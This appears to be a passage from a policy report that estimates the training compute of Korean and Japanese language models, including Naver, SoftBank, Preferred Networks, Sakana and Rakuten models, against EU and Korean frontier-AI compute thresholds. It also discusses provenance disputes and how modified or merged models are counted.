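| HyperCLOVA (2021) | 82 billion | 300 billion, disclosed | 1.5 × 10^23 | 68 times |
| HCX-L (2024) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Probably below 10^25 | Unknown |
| HyperCLOVA X THINK (2025) | 14–32 billion, inferred | 7 trillion, disclosed, plus a third stage | 0.6–1.3 × 10^24 | 7–17 times |
| 32B Think | 32 billion | 6 trillion, disclosed, plus three stages | 1.2 × 10^24, at most about 2.3 × 10^24 | 4–9 times |
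| 8B Omni | 8 billion | 6–20 trillion, assumed | 2.9–9.6 × 10^23 | 10–35 times |
| SEED 4B | 4 billion | 6–20 trillion, assumed | 1.4–4.8 × 10^23 | 21–69 times |

### Smaller models with more compute behind them

Naver's open models have become smaller without a drop in training compute. 32B Think has 61% fewer parameters than the 2021 model but took about eight times as much compute, because Naver trained it on twenty times as many tokens. A legal threshold based on parameters would have treated it as the lesser model, while a compute threshold reflects the increase in training, as intended.

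It works less well when a developer makes a small model out of a large one. Naver made SEED 14B Think by pruning the least important parameters from THINK, then training what remained to imitate the larger model. Naver's *HyperCLOVAX SEED Think 14B* reports compute use of 68,049 A100-hours at 50% utilisation, or 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP. That is below even the EU's rough threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models.

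However, that figure seems to leave out the training of THINK, from which the smaller model inherited parameters. Including it could raise the total to about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, 36 times as much. The EU's exclusion for "parent" models covers a model that the new one merely imitates, but it is harder to apply here because the new model also keeps some of the parent's parameters.

Better methods weaken the link further. Naver's *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026) reports that SEED 4B, with half the parameters of 8B Omni, beat it on every benchmark in the comparison. The gap was largest in mathematics and reasoning, which Naver attributes to reinforcement learning and training on long reasoning chains.

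### What Naver is training now

Naver's flagship model, by contrast, is getting larger. 현 (2026), in *[단독]네이버 차세대 AI 모델, '사용량 1위' 中 넘어 글로벌 주도권 잡는다*, reported in June that the next HyperCLOVA X would have about 500 billion parameters. In late October, a Naver official told ZDNet Korea that the company was still increasing the parameter count, while tailoring the model behind its AI search to that service.

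The total parameter count is a poor guide to training compute, which depends on how many parameters are active. The model would cross 10^25 FLOP after 3.3 trillion tokens if all 500 billion parameters were active, but only after 45 trillion if 37 billion were active, as in K-EXAONE 2.0. Naver will probably build something closer to the second case, because it wants to compete with DeepSeek and Xiaomi on performance for the price, and a dense model of that size would be expensive to run.

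Naver also leads a government project to build mixture-of-experts AI models for cybersecurity, with about 700 billion parameters. Its consortium is developing two models in parallel, a defensive one built from HyperCLOVA X and an offensive one built from LG's EXAONE. Naver began pre-training on its 4,000 B200 GPUs before the project formally started in September.

At 40% utilisation, those chips perform 10^25 operations in 32 days and 10^26 in about ten and a half months. Naver could therefore cross the EU threshold with a single training run of ordinary length, but to reach the Korean threshold it would have to use the whole cluster to train one model for nearly a year.

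The offensive model may need even less. If it starts from K-EXAONE 2.0's parameters, its total would include the 3.6 to 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP estimated for that model and its predecessor together, and Naver's cluster could supply the compute still needed to reach 10^25 FLOP in nine days to three weeks. Nothing public shows that Naver will use the chips this way. But the consortium plans to publish the finished models as open source for commercial use. If they are offered in the EU, they could fall under the EU's presumption while remaining far below Korea's threshold.

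### The dispute over Alibaba's encoder

Naver entered 32B Think in the national competition. According to Venture Square, a Korean start-up news site, Naver was among the four teams that performed well enough to advance. The ministry still eliminated Naver on 15 January 2026 because part of the model came from Alibaba.

The dispute was over the parameters of the vision encoder, a small network that turns an image into numbers that the language model can process. Naver acknowledges in its technical report that the encoder uses the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. Lee (2026), in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model*, reported an analysis that found a cosine similarity of 99.51% between the two encoders' parameters. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and two encoders trained separately from random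 starting values would not normally score close to that. Naver admitted using Alibaba's encoder. It also states in its report that the encoder's parameters stayed adjustable throughout Naver's training, which is consistent with a score just below 100%.

The ministry held that using a borrowed encoder with its trained weights failed the competition's independence standard. Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reported a complaint that the evaluation had not taken Naver's explanation into account. Naver nevertheless accepted the result and told Digital Today that it was not considering a second bid.

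Naver gave a fuller answer in June with SEED 4B. It built a vision encoder of about 637 million parameters, starting from random values, and its own audio encoder. It conceded that fine-tuning someone else's encoder is common and quickly gives good performance. Naver had done this before the competition too, when an experimental version of THINK that could read images used Google's SigLIP-2 encoder. The argument for building its own encoders, though slower, is that military and public-sector customers want to know exactly what a model contains.

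### What counts as homegrown

The competition's rule is clear, but it covers only one kind of dependence. Naver fine-tuned another Alibaba model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, to score Korean web pages and used the scores to decide which were good enough to train 32B Think on. It also adapted its tokenizer from one by OpenAI. Neither leaves any foreign parameters in the finished language model, though the scoring model helped determine what it learned.

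Naver's work with Nvidia raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Naver belongs to the coalition that develops Nvidia's open Nemotron models, and iNews24's *엔비디아 부사장 "네이버와 한국 특화 AI 개발"* (2026) reports that the members share training data, tasks and reinforcement learning environments. Naver (2026) maintains that HyperCLOVA X is still its own model because it trains the model from scratch itself. That would satisfy the rule that disqualified Naver in January, even if much of the training recipe and some of the data came from an American company.

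Neither frontier law has a test based on where a model's components come from. 32B Think counts as homegrown in this report because a Korean company developed it, and its status under Article 32 would be the same with a Chinese encoder, a Korean one or none.

The encoder could still affect the compute total. Korea's first condition concerns the cumulative compute used to train a system, and an encoder is part of the system. Under the draft notice, all training-related computation counts unless it made no material contribution to performance. A model can't interpret images without its encoder, so the natural reading is that Alibaba's compute counts. But the part of the draft that BSA quotes doesn't specify whether an operator must include training that another company did, or what to do if that company never published a figure.

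The answer makes no difference for 32B Think. Naver trained its own encoder on about 30 billion image–text samples, which took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP if the encoder split each image into 256 pieces. A similar amount for Alibaba's encoder would add less than 3% to the estimate.

A much stricter reading would count the training of the whole model the encoder came from. The largest language model Alibaba could have paired with the encoder is Qwen-2.5 72B, and adding its 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP would bring the total to 9.1 × 10^24. That is less than a tenth of the Korean threshold but close to the EU one, even though the encoder has only about 2% of the parameters in Naver's model.

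### Naver's own safety framework

Naver has had a safety framework since 2024, well before the AI Basic Act took effect. It was among the companies that agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish one. METR, an American evaluation organisation, lists Naver's framework in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* alongside those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The first version covered two kinds of risk, loss of control and misuse. To address loss of control, Naver sorted AI systems into "hyperscale", "frontier" and "future" AI, and defined frontier AI as having the best capabilities available now or soon. It aimed to assess frontier systems every three months, or sooner if their performance rose sixfold. To address misuse, it matched safeguards to each system's purpose and treated special uses such as biochemistry more strictly.

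Naver (2024) explained that compute can indicate capability, which is also the reasoning behind the legal thresholds. But Naver's trigger was a sixfold increase in capability, whereas the law sets a fixed amount of compute. If Naver had measured capability by compute alone, the eightfold rise in compute from the 2021 model to 32B Think would have exceeded its trigger. Under Article 32, 32B Think would need about 87 times its estimated compute to meet just the first of three conditions.

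Naver has since moved away from this approach in its *AI Safety Framework 2.0*, which cites the AI Basic Act as one reason for the revision and describes itself as "service-centered". Edaily reports that the old framework covered individual models, while the new one covers services that may run on several models and judges them by context as well as performance. This suits a company that puts AI into search and shopping, and it is closer to the Act's rules on high-impact uses than to Article 32.

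Naver doesn't seem to have said publicly whether it thinks any HyperCLOVA X model falls under Article 32. On these estimates, no released version of known size falls under it. The framework is voluntary, so Naver can change its scope or triggers at any time, as it did with version 2.0.

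## SoftBank and Preferred Networks: Japanese models trained from scratch

Japan has no compute threshold, so comparing its models with the EU and Korean thresholds is hypothetical unless a developer offers a model in Europe, where the EU rules apply. Every Japanese from-scratch model with published parameter and token counts was trained with less than a quarter of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A few models without both counts could be closer to it, chiefly SoftBank's largest.

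### SoftBank's Sarashina models

SB Intuitions, a subsidiary of the telecoms company SoftBank, develops the Sarashina series of language models. The download page for SB Intuitions' *Sarashina2-70B* lists three dense models, each trained on 2.1 trillion tokens. For the largest:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2.1 × 10^12) ≈ 8.8 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about an eleventh of the EU threshold. The same formula gives 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the 13-billion-parameter version and 8.8 × 10^22 for the 7-billion one, so only the larger of these two exceeds the EU's rough 10^23 cutoff for a general-purpose model.

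In June 2024, SB Intuitions (2024) set a target of building a 390-billion-parameter model by the end of that fiscal year. It has since built a larger one, which SB Intuitions' *Sarashina2-8x70B* describes as a mixture-of-experts model with over 450 billion parameters, upcycled from Sarashina2-70B much as LG upcycled K-EXAONE. The page doesn't give the number of active parameters or training tokens, but we can guess the number of active parameters from the sizes of the two models. If "8x70B" means that SB Intuitions made eight copies of part of the network, the seven extra copies added about 380 billion parameters, or 54 billion each, leaving about 16 billion shared by all the copies. If the router picks two experts for each token, a common choice, about 125 billion parameters are active.

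If the second run also used 2.1 trillion tokens, it took 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total including the original model's training is 2.5 × 10^24. The total would reach the EU threshold only if the second run used about 12 trillion tokens. SB Intuitions did use 10 trillion for a much smaller model, and using that many here would bring the total to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the threshold. That much further training is unlikely, since upcycling is meant to save compute. Reaching the Korean threshold of 10^26 FLOP would take more than 130 trillion tokens.

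SoftBank sells a smaller model, Sarashina mini, which has 70 billion parameters. SoftBank (2025) presents it as a lightweight model based on what the company learned from building a 460-billion-parameter Sarashina, probably the 8x70B model or a close relative. SB Intuitions made Sarashina mini partly by distillation, and its token count isn't public. Training on 2.1 to 10 trillion tokens would have taken 0.9 to 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and reaching the EU threshold would have taken 24 trillion tokens. The larger model's training would fall under the EU's exclusion for "parent" models, provided that Sarashina mini was only trained to imitate that model and didn't inherit its parameters.

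The training compute of SB Intuitions' newest models can't be estimated. 林 (2026), in *国産AI「Sarashina」が無料で試せるWebサイト、ソフトバンク子会社が公開*, reported the free test release of six Sarashina3 models on 13 October 2026, including a "mini" for conversation and a "nano" for simple tasks in bulk, but gave no sizes or token counts. A large run is possible, since SB Intuitions' *SoftBank Corp. to Build the World's Largest AI Computing Infrastructure* (2025) announced a system of over 4,000 Blackwell chips, about as many as Naver's cluster has. A system that size could perform 10^25 operations in roughly a month. The names suggest that these are smaller models, though SoftBank has also used "mini" for a model with 70 billion parameters, Sarashina mini.

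SoftBank also has a plan that would make its training compute harder to count. In a second article, SoftBank (2025) proposed combining several 70-billion-parameter models with different specialities and training the result further, as a step toward a model with about a trillion parameters. The EU counts all the compute used to train models that are later merged. If SoftBank trained ten specialists from scratch, each with as much compute as Sarashina2-70B, they would add 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP to the combined model's total before any further training. If the specialists all started from one trained model, that model's compute would presumably count once, and the total would be much lower.

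### Preferred Networks' PLaMo models

Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, trains the PLaMo series of models. *PLaMo-100B* (Abe, Chubachi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company trained a 100-billion-parameter model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens. That works out to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eighth of the EU threshold.

According to slides from a Google Cloud event in Tokyo, pre-training took about three months on H100 chips, but the slides don't give the number of chips. At 40% utilisation, about 390 would have been enough, whereas crossing the EU threshold in the same time would have taken about 3,250.

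For PLaMo 2, the company aimed for a model a twelfth the size. It first trained a model with 31 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, using 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. It then pruned that model to 8 billion parameters and retrained the result to imitate the original. Project results published by NEDO, the government agency that helped fund the work, also describe "weight reusing", in which the parameters of a small model become the starting values for the next size up. The total should therefore include some of the compute used to train the smaller models. Doubling the FLOP for the 31-billion-parameter model should cover both that compute and the retraining after pruning.

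Generating synthetic data could add to the compute total. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) says that the company used extensive synthetic text to make up for a shortage of data. Generating a trillion tokens with a model as large as PLaMo-100B would take 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which the EU would count if the text isn't public. With this included, the total would be just under 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold.

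The latest series, PLaMo 3, reverses the fall in training compute. Preferred Networks developed it with NICT, a government research institute for communications technology. The download page for Preferred Networks' *PLaMo 3 NICT 2604 31B Base* discloses that the company distilled this model, on 1.5 trillion tokens, from one with 120 billion parameters that it had trained on 3 trillion. The formula gives 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP for the smaller model. If the larger one is dense, it took:

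6 × (120 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The teacher thus took almost eight times as much compute to train as the downloadable model. Distillation also requires running the teacher over the training text, and one forward pass over 1.5 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, more than it took to train the student. The EU's exclusion covers training a parent model, but it is less clear whether it covers running one. Counting everything would put the downloadable model at 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so it is below the EU threshold either way.

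Preferred Networks also used outside data, including a sample of Nvidia's pre-training data and collections from Hugging Face. Because these are public, the compute used to generate any synthetic text in them does not count toward the EU total.

Preferred Networks released the commercial version, PLaMo 3.0 Prime, on 22 June 2026 with a reasoning mode (Morishige, 2026, *I tried PLaMo 3.0 Prime*). Its size doesn't seem to be public. Even if it is the 120-billion-parameter model, Preferred Networks would have needed about 8 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning to reach the EU threshold, nearly three times as many as it used for pre-training.

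### Publicly funded research models

LLM-jp, a public project led by the National Institute of Informatics, trained one of the largest Japanese models with disclosed inputs. The National Institute of Informatics (2024) reports about 172 billion parameters and 2.1 trillion training tokens, which gives 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, nearly the same as for the PLaMo 3 teacher.

The models in the project's next series are much smaller. FriendliAI's *llm-jp-4-8b-instruct* lists a dense model with 8.6 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 32 billion, of which about 3 billion are active. The dense model would need 194 trillion training tokens to reach the EU threshold.

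According to a project summary from ABCI, a national AI supercomputing service, NICT trained a larger model of its own from scratch, with 208 billion parameters, and prepared 12 terabytes of Japanese text, some of it synthetic text from Preferred Networks. A Japanese character usually takes three bytes, and a token covers perhaps one and a half to two characters, so the text comes to between 2 and 2.7 trillion tokens. One pass over it would take 2.5 to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the model is dense. This estimate is less certain than the one for LLM-jp, because NICT may also have used text in other languages or repeated some of the Japanese. The model would have needed 8 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold.

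### The estimates against both thresholds

The table uses the EU's method of counting inherited parameters. The "at most" figures include the larger allowances explained above and, for PLaMo 3 31B, the teacher model. The token range for LLM-jp-4 is the one assumed earlier for LG.

| Model | Parameters in the formula | Training tokens | Estimate (FLOP) | To reach EU line | To reach Korean line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
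| Sarashina2-70B | 70 billion | 2.1 trillion, disclosed | 8.8 × 10^23 | 11 times | 113 times |
| Sarashina2-8x70B | 125 billion active, inferred | 2.1 trillion, assumed, plus Sarashina2-70B's training | 2.5 × 10^24, at most 8.4 × 10^24 | 1.2–4 times | 12–41 times |
| Sarashina mini | 70 billion | 2.1–10 trillion, assumed | 0.9–4.2 × 10^24 | 2.4–11 times | 24–113 times |
| Sarashina3 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None | Unknown | Unknown |
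| PLaMo-100B | 100 billion | 2 trillion, disclosed | 1.2 × 10^24 | 8 times | 83 times |
| PLaMo 2 8B | 31 billion before pruning | 2 trillion, disclosed | 3.7 × 10^23, at most 1 × 10^24 | 10–27 times | 100–270 times |
| PLaMo 3 teacher | 120 billion | 3 trillion, disclosed | 2.2 × 10^24 | 5 times | 46 times |
| PLaMo 3 31B | 31 billion | 1.5 trillion, disclosed | 2.8 × 10^23, at most 2.8 × 10^24 | 4–36 times | 36–360 times |
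| LLM-jp-3 172B | 172 billion | 2.1 trillion, disclosed | 2.2 × 10^24 | 5 times | 46 times |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 8.6 billion | 10–20 trillion, assumed | 0.5–1.0 × 10^24 | 10–19 times | 97–194 times |
| NICT 208B | 208 billion | 2–2.7 trillion, inferred from file size | 2.5–3.3 × 10^24 | 3–4 times | 30–40 times |

PLaMo-100B and LLM-jp-3 have several times as many active parameters as any model in the Korean competition. Their compute stays down because they were trained on only 2 or 3 trillion tokens of text, compared with the 8 to 12 trillion that SK Telecom, Upstage and Motif used.

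### Why the training runs are small

The limited supply of Japanese text is part of the reason. NICT told ABCI that it had built 22.9 terabytes of pre-training data from 38 billion Japanese web pages, as far as it knew the largest such collection in the world. It also reported expanding this to 44.3 terabytes in fiscal 2025. By the same conversion, the larger collection holds roughly 7 to 10 trillion tokens, while a 120-billion-parameter model would need 14 trillion to reach the EU threshold. Developers can add English text, as Preferred Networks did for the PLaMo 3 teacher, whose data were 44% English and 31% Japanese. But a company that sells its models on their Japanese ability has less to gain from each additional trillion tokens of English.

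Tokenizers designed for Japanese lower the total further. SB Intuitions claims, according to 林, that its tokenizer represents the same sentence in half as many tokens as an American model's. If so, training a model of a given size on the same text takes half the compute.

Customers also have reasons to want small models. In *Challengers Taking on Generative AI to Shape the Future* (2025), an interview published by the government support programme GENIAC, Preferred Networks' engineers say PLaMo 2 was meant to keep the performance of the 100-billion-parameter model while cutting the cost of running it by more than 90%. By the company's own results, it succeeded. In NEDO's summary, the 8-billion-parameter PLaMo 2 model scores 0.63 on JMMLU, a Japanese general knowledge test, against 0.57 for PLaMo-100B, and 7.0 against 6.4 on a conversation test. The smaller model also took less compute to train,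 even counting the compute used for its predecessors.

Preferred Networks offers PLaMo for customers to run on their own premises, which is easier with a model that fits on a few chips. SoftBank wants similar customers. It announced that it would offer Sarashina from June through a cloud service in its own Japanese data centres, citing demand from companies and local governments that want control over their data (SoftBank, 2026). Neither offering requires a model that can compete with the best American ones at everything.

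Chips and money limited Preferred Networks more than SoftBank. At an assumed $2 to $4 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, pre-training PLaMo-100B would have cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million, and a run at the EU threshold would cost $14 million to $28 million. The second amount is large for a project that relies on public support for its computing but small for SoftBank, so the size of Sarashina has probably been more a matter of choice since SoftBank's Blackwell chips arrived in July 2025.

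### GENIAC and the national model company

The Japanese government supports much of this work through GENIAC (Generative AI Accelerator Challenge), which the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) runs with NEDO. The programme helps developers obtain computing and assemble datasets, and gets them to share what they learn. It supported PLaMo-100B in its first round and PLaMo 2 in its second.

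The GENIAC programme now extends beyond language models. In September 2026 it selected a robotics project by SB Intuitions, described in *製造現場を自動化するロボット向けのVLA基盤モデルおよび遠隔支援システムの開発が、経済産業省とNEDOが推進する国家プロジェクトGENIACに採択* (2026). The company will train one model for two-armed factory robots on about 10,000 hours of manufacturing data, and a second to predict when the robot is about to fail so that a person can step in remotely.

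The government is backing a single company to build a large national model. The Daily Star's *Japan plans $19 billion domestic AI project* described the original plan, citing the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun. METI would provide about 1 trillion yen over five years from fiscal 2026 to a new company led by SoftBank, and SoftBank would separately spend 2 trillion yen on data centres. The company would have about 100 engineers and aim first for a model with a trillion parameters. By April 2026, The Decoder was reporting that this model was due by the end of the decade and that the project would focus on AI that controls robots and machinery.

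The company is now called Noetra. According to Honda's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model*, 44 companies and organisations have invested, with SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda at the core. Preferred Networks has invested and is also sending engineers. Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, ran SB Intuitions when it released its first Sarashina models. Noetra plans to work in phases from fiscal 2026, starting with a reasoning model. It wants a model that handles text, images, video and audio by fiscal 2028, and one that understands physical space by fiscal 2030. The announcement doesn't repeat the trillion-parameter target.

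IDC's *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026) puts METI's total funding at 1 trillion yen, with 387.3 billion yen in the first year. The first year's funding is about $2.6 billion at The Decoder's exchange rate. A training run at the EU threshold would cost roughly 1% of that, so a limited budget will no longer explain why a Japanese model is small.

Whether the trillion-parameter model would cross either threshold depends on how many of its parameters are active and how many tokens it is trained on. If Noetra built it like Mistral Large 4, with 49 billion active parameters, it would cross the EU threshold at 34 trillion tokens and the Korean one at 340 trillion. A dense model of the same size would cross them at 1.7 trillion and 17 trillion tokens.

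### What the developers owe in Japan and in Europe

Under the AI Promotion Act, SoftBank and Preferred Networks have only a general duty to cooperate with the government, and their other safety work is largely voluntary. In April 2025 the OECD published Preferred Networks' *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), in which the company answers standard questions about how it identifies and manages risks. Companies that use advanced AI without developing it can also report, so taking part doesn't classify PLaMo as a frontier model. SB Intuitions began joint research with NICT in February 2026. According to NICT (2026), NICT improves safety data and develops ways to detect and suppress inappropriate outputs, while SB Intuitions trains the models and works on alignment and guardrails.

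In February 2024, a working group in the Liberal Democratic Party, Japan's main conservative party, outlined a law under which the government would designate foundation models of a certain scale and purpose. Their developers would have had to test the models and report to the government, or face penalties. The outline did not specify what scale would count and gave no compute figure, and the 2025 Act left out this frontier tier.

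The EU's lower-level rules are a more immediate concern for Preferred Networks. It offers the PLaMo 3 31B weights for download under a worldwide licence, which on Quinn Emanuel's broad reading probably places the model on the EU market. At 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, the model is above the rough threshold for a general-purpose model, so the four basic duties would apply. The licence does not qualify for the open-source exemption from two of those duties, because it limits commercial use to registered users with annual revenue of at most 1 billion yen. The model is also too recent for the transition period that runs to August 2027. That period would still cover Sarashina2-70B, which SB Intuitions released in 2024, if that model is on the EU market.

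## Sakana AI and other developers that build on foreign models

Many Japanese developers build on models that foreign companies have already trained. The resulting derived models can be far more capable than models trained from scratch with only the developer's own compute. The best-known of these developers is Sakana AI, which David Ha, Llion Jones and Ren Ito founded in Tokyo in 2023. None of the developers covered here seems to have frontier duties, although at least one Japanese-language derived model has a total training compute well above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

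### How evolutionary model merging works

Two models with the same architecture have matching lists of parameters, so a developer can average them entry by entry:

new value = λ × first model's value + (1 − λ) × second model's value

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each model contributes. This usually works only if both models descend from the same base model. In that case, the developer can also subtract the base from each descendant, leaving only the changes from later training, and add a weighted mix of those changes back to the base.

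Choosing the weights by hand takes experience and luck. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) used an evolutionary algorithm instead in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*. They merged three models with 7 billion parameters each, one good at Japanese and two good at mathematics in English. All three descended from Mistral-7B, a French model.

The algorithm chose six numbers, two for each model, which set how strongly to weight that model's changes and what share of them to keep. It tested a few sets of these numbers at a time by building a merged model from each and scoring it on 1,069 school maths problems in Japanese. It then picked new sets close to those that had scored best. After 1,000 trials, the researchers kept the merged model with the best score.

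On 250 separate problems, the merged model got 52% right, while the three originals got between 10% and 30%. Without the search, the same merging method with standard settings reached only 35%. Fine-tuning the originals on the same 1,069 problems reached 43% at best.

Sakana's researchers also tried keeping the parameters fixed and changing the path through the layers, so that the output of a layer in one model could go into a layer of another. Combining the two methods raised the maths score to 55%, but the score on a general test of Japanese fell from 70.5 to 66.2.

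Merging takes little compute because it involves no training. Each trial only runs the merged model on the problems, at two operations per parameter per token. Assuming 500 tokens per problem, the 1,000 trials took:

2 × (7 × 10^9) × 500 × 1,069 × 1,000 ≈ 7.5 × 10^18 FLOP

That is less than a millionth of the EU threshold. It is also less than 0.2% of the compute that the Japanese model's developers used to teach it Japanese by training it on 100 billion extra tokens. Newer search methods need even less. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Bayesian optimisation, which uses past trials to predict which settings are worth testing, gives competitive results with far fewer trials.

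Other developers had already trained the models that Sakana combined. Counting all of that training, as the EU does for merged models, would still leave Sakana's model far below the threshold, because it has only 7 billion parameters.

### Which models Sakana's products use

Sakana AI builds its current products by further training other companies' models and by calling them. Sakana Namazu, a Japanese language model that customers use through an interface, is a version of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Sakana trained it further on in-house data to suit Japanese business and to make it less likely to avoid certain topics. The model's score rose from 34% to 56% on Sakana's own test of whether answers lean toward one country's values.

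A smaller version came out on 25 November. According to Sakana AI's *Sakana Namazu Small* (2026), it starts from the base model of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. Sakana continued the pre-training and did all the later training itself, drawing on GENIAC-supported research. Sakana gives no token count, but a model with 3 billion active parameters would need about 560 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold.

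The extra training changed the model a good deal. It scored 73.5 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, compared with 29.3 for Nvidia's finished version. It did slightly worse than Nvidia's version on two tests of recalling facts from memory.

Sakana's other main product, Fugu, is a language model that passes work to other companies' models. When Fugu launched in June 2026, those included Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT 5.5. The company's chatbot, Sakana Chat, runs on Fugu and Namazu. Sakana AI's *Building Frontier AI in Japan* page also lists the products Marlin and Translate, but it isn't clear which models they use.

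Sakana also wants to train models from scratch. In October, Sakana AI (2026) announced a series of models provisionally called Sawara, and it hopes to release a small first model in spring 2027. Ha has described pre-training, post-training and the coordination of other models as the three pillars of Japan's independence in AI. Sakana does not yet sell anything based on its own pre-training.

### Whose compute counts

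Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company usually becomes the provider of a model it modifies if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. That figure is a rough test of whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A modifier may have no way to know or estimate the original's compute. In that case, according to the law firm Freshfields, it uses a fixed amount:

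- a third of 10^25 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^24, if the original has systemic risk
- a third of 10^23 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^22, if it doesn't

This test applies only to outside companies. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that a model still counts as the same model when its original developer trains it further. An outside company that becomes a provider has duties only for its modification. The original developer keeps its own duties, so both companies may have to comply, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* points out.

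The one-third test leaves a gap just below the EU threshold. If the original model took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP to train, a modification that adds less than a third can push the total past the threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so training it on about 5 trillion more tokens would add only about 27% but bring the total above 10^25. The modifier wouldn't be a provider under the one-third test, and Alibaba wouldn't have done the training that crossed the threshold. The Commission could still argue that the modification changed the model significantly, because the one-third figure is only an indication.

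Merging is harder to classify. The Commission counts the compute used to train the models being merged toward the new model's total. If the one-third test works the same way, merging two separately trained models of equal compute adds 100% to the compute of either one, and the company that merges them becomes a provider even if it trains nothing itself. If the test counts only the company's own work, merging would never make it a provider, because searching for a good merge uses almost no compute.

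Compute is also a poor measure of how much a modification matters. A short round of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, which may increase systemic risk more than further training on trillions of tokens of Japanese text would.

South Korea's treatment of modified systems is less clear, because the part of the draft notice that BSA quotes doesn't settle whether another company's training counts toward the total. The same question applies to Naver's borrowed encoder.

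Whether the original training counts would matter most for an open model already trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If it counts, a Korean company could meet the first condition by briefly fine-tuning such a model. Otherwise, hardly any derived model would ever meet it.

### A worked example with DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Microsoft's *DeepSeek-V3* page lists 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training:

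6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

If a Japanese company downloads the model and trains it further on Japanese text, the number of active parameters stays the same, so each new token takes as much compute as each original one. The company would therefore become a provider once the new text exceeded a third of the original 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 4.9 trillion.

| Point reached | Added compute | Added tokens |
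|---|---|---|
| EU fallback figure, for use only if the original's compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 150 billion |
| One-third test, which makes the company a provider | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.9 trillion |
| EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in total | 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 30 trillion |
| Korean threshold of 10^26 FLOP in total | 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 436 trillion |

The last two rows include DeepSeek's own training. If only the Japanese company's training counted, it would need 45 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold and 450 trillion to reach the Korean one. With reinforcement learning, which takes more compute per token, all these token counts would be a quarter lower.

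The fallback figure is about 33 times stricter than the one-third test for this model, so the company has good reason to estimate the original model's compute. The parameter and token counts are public, so it could hardly argue that it was unable to estimate it.

At $2 to $4 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, becoming a provider would cost about $1.5 million to $3.1 million, and crossing the EU threshold $9 million to $19 million. A company that stopped between those two points would have to meet the basic duties for its modification but would not fall under the EU presumption.

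### Rakuten AI 3.0 and other derived models

The Japanese online retailer Rakuten probably built Rakuten AI 3.0 by training DeepSeek-V3 further. It released the model in March 2026, and GENIAC paid part of the training cost. Rakuten (2026) called it Japan's largest high-performance AI model. The download page lists 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, the same numbers as DeepSeek-V3.

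Rakuten doesn't name a base model in its announcements. In December 2025, it credited "the best models from the open source community", and in the March announcement it used almost the same sentence without the word "models". Rakuten was more open about its 2024 model, RakutenAI-7B, which it says is based on Mistral-7B.

The news site Coinlive reported that Hugging Face users found the label "deepseek_v3" in Rakuten AI 3.0's configuration file. King of Computer Media's *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026) also reported a dispute over a missing MIT licence.

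The label shows which architecture Rakuten used, but it doesn't prove that Rakuten started from DeepSeek's parameters. A company can copy a design and train it from random values, as the Korean competition allows. Rakuten may have had enough hardware to do so. Bloomberg's *Rakuten AI Boss Diverges From Big Tech in Prioritizing Low Cost* (2025) reports that Rakuten's AI team has "thousands" of Nvidia chips. At 40% utilisation, 2,000 H100s could repeat DeepSeek-V3's pre-training in 48 days.

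Comparing the two sets of parameters, as an analyst did with Naver's encoder, would probably settle the question. Still, a company that had trained a model of this size from scratch would have strong reason to advertise it, and Rakuten instead credits other people's work.

Rakuten is probably not the provider of a modified model under the one-third test, though it hasn't disclosed how many tokens it added. Rakuten (2025) describes fine-tuning on proprietary data, which usually takes far fewer than the 4.9 trillion tokens needed to reach the one-third threshold. If Rakuten used 100 billion tokens, as the developers of the Japanese model in Sakana's merge did, it added 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is less than 1% of the original model's compute and also below the fallback figure. It is still possible that Rakuten reached the threshold, because the same 2,000 chips could do enough training in 16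 days.

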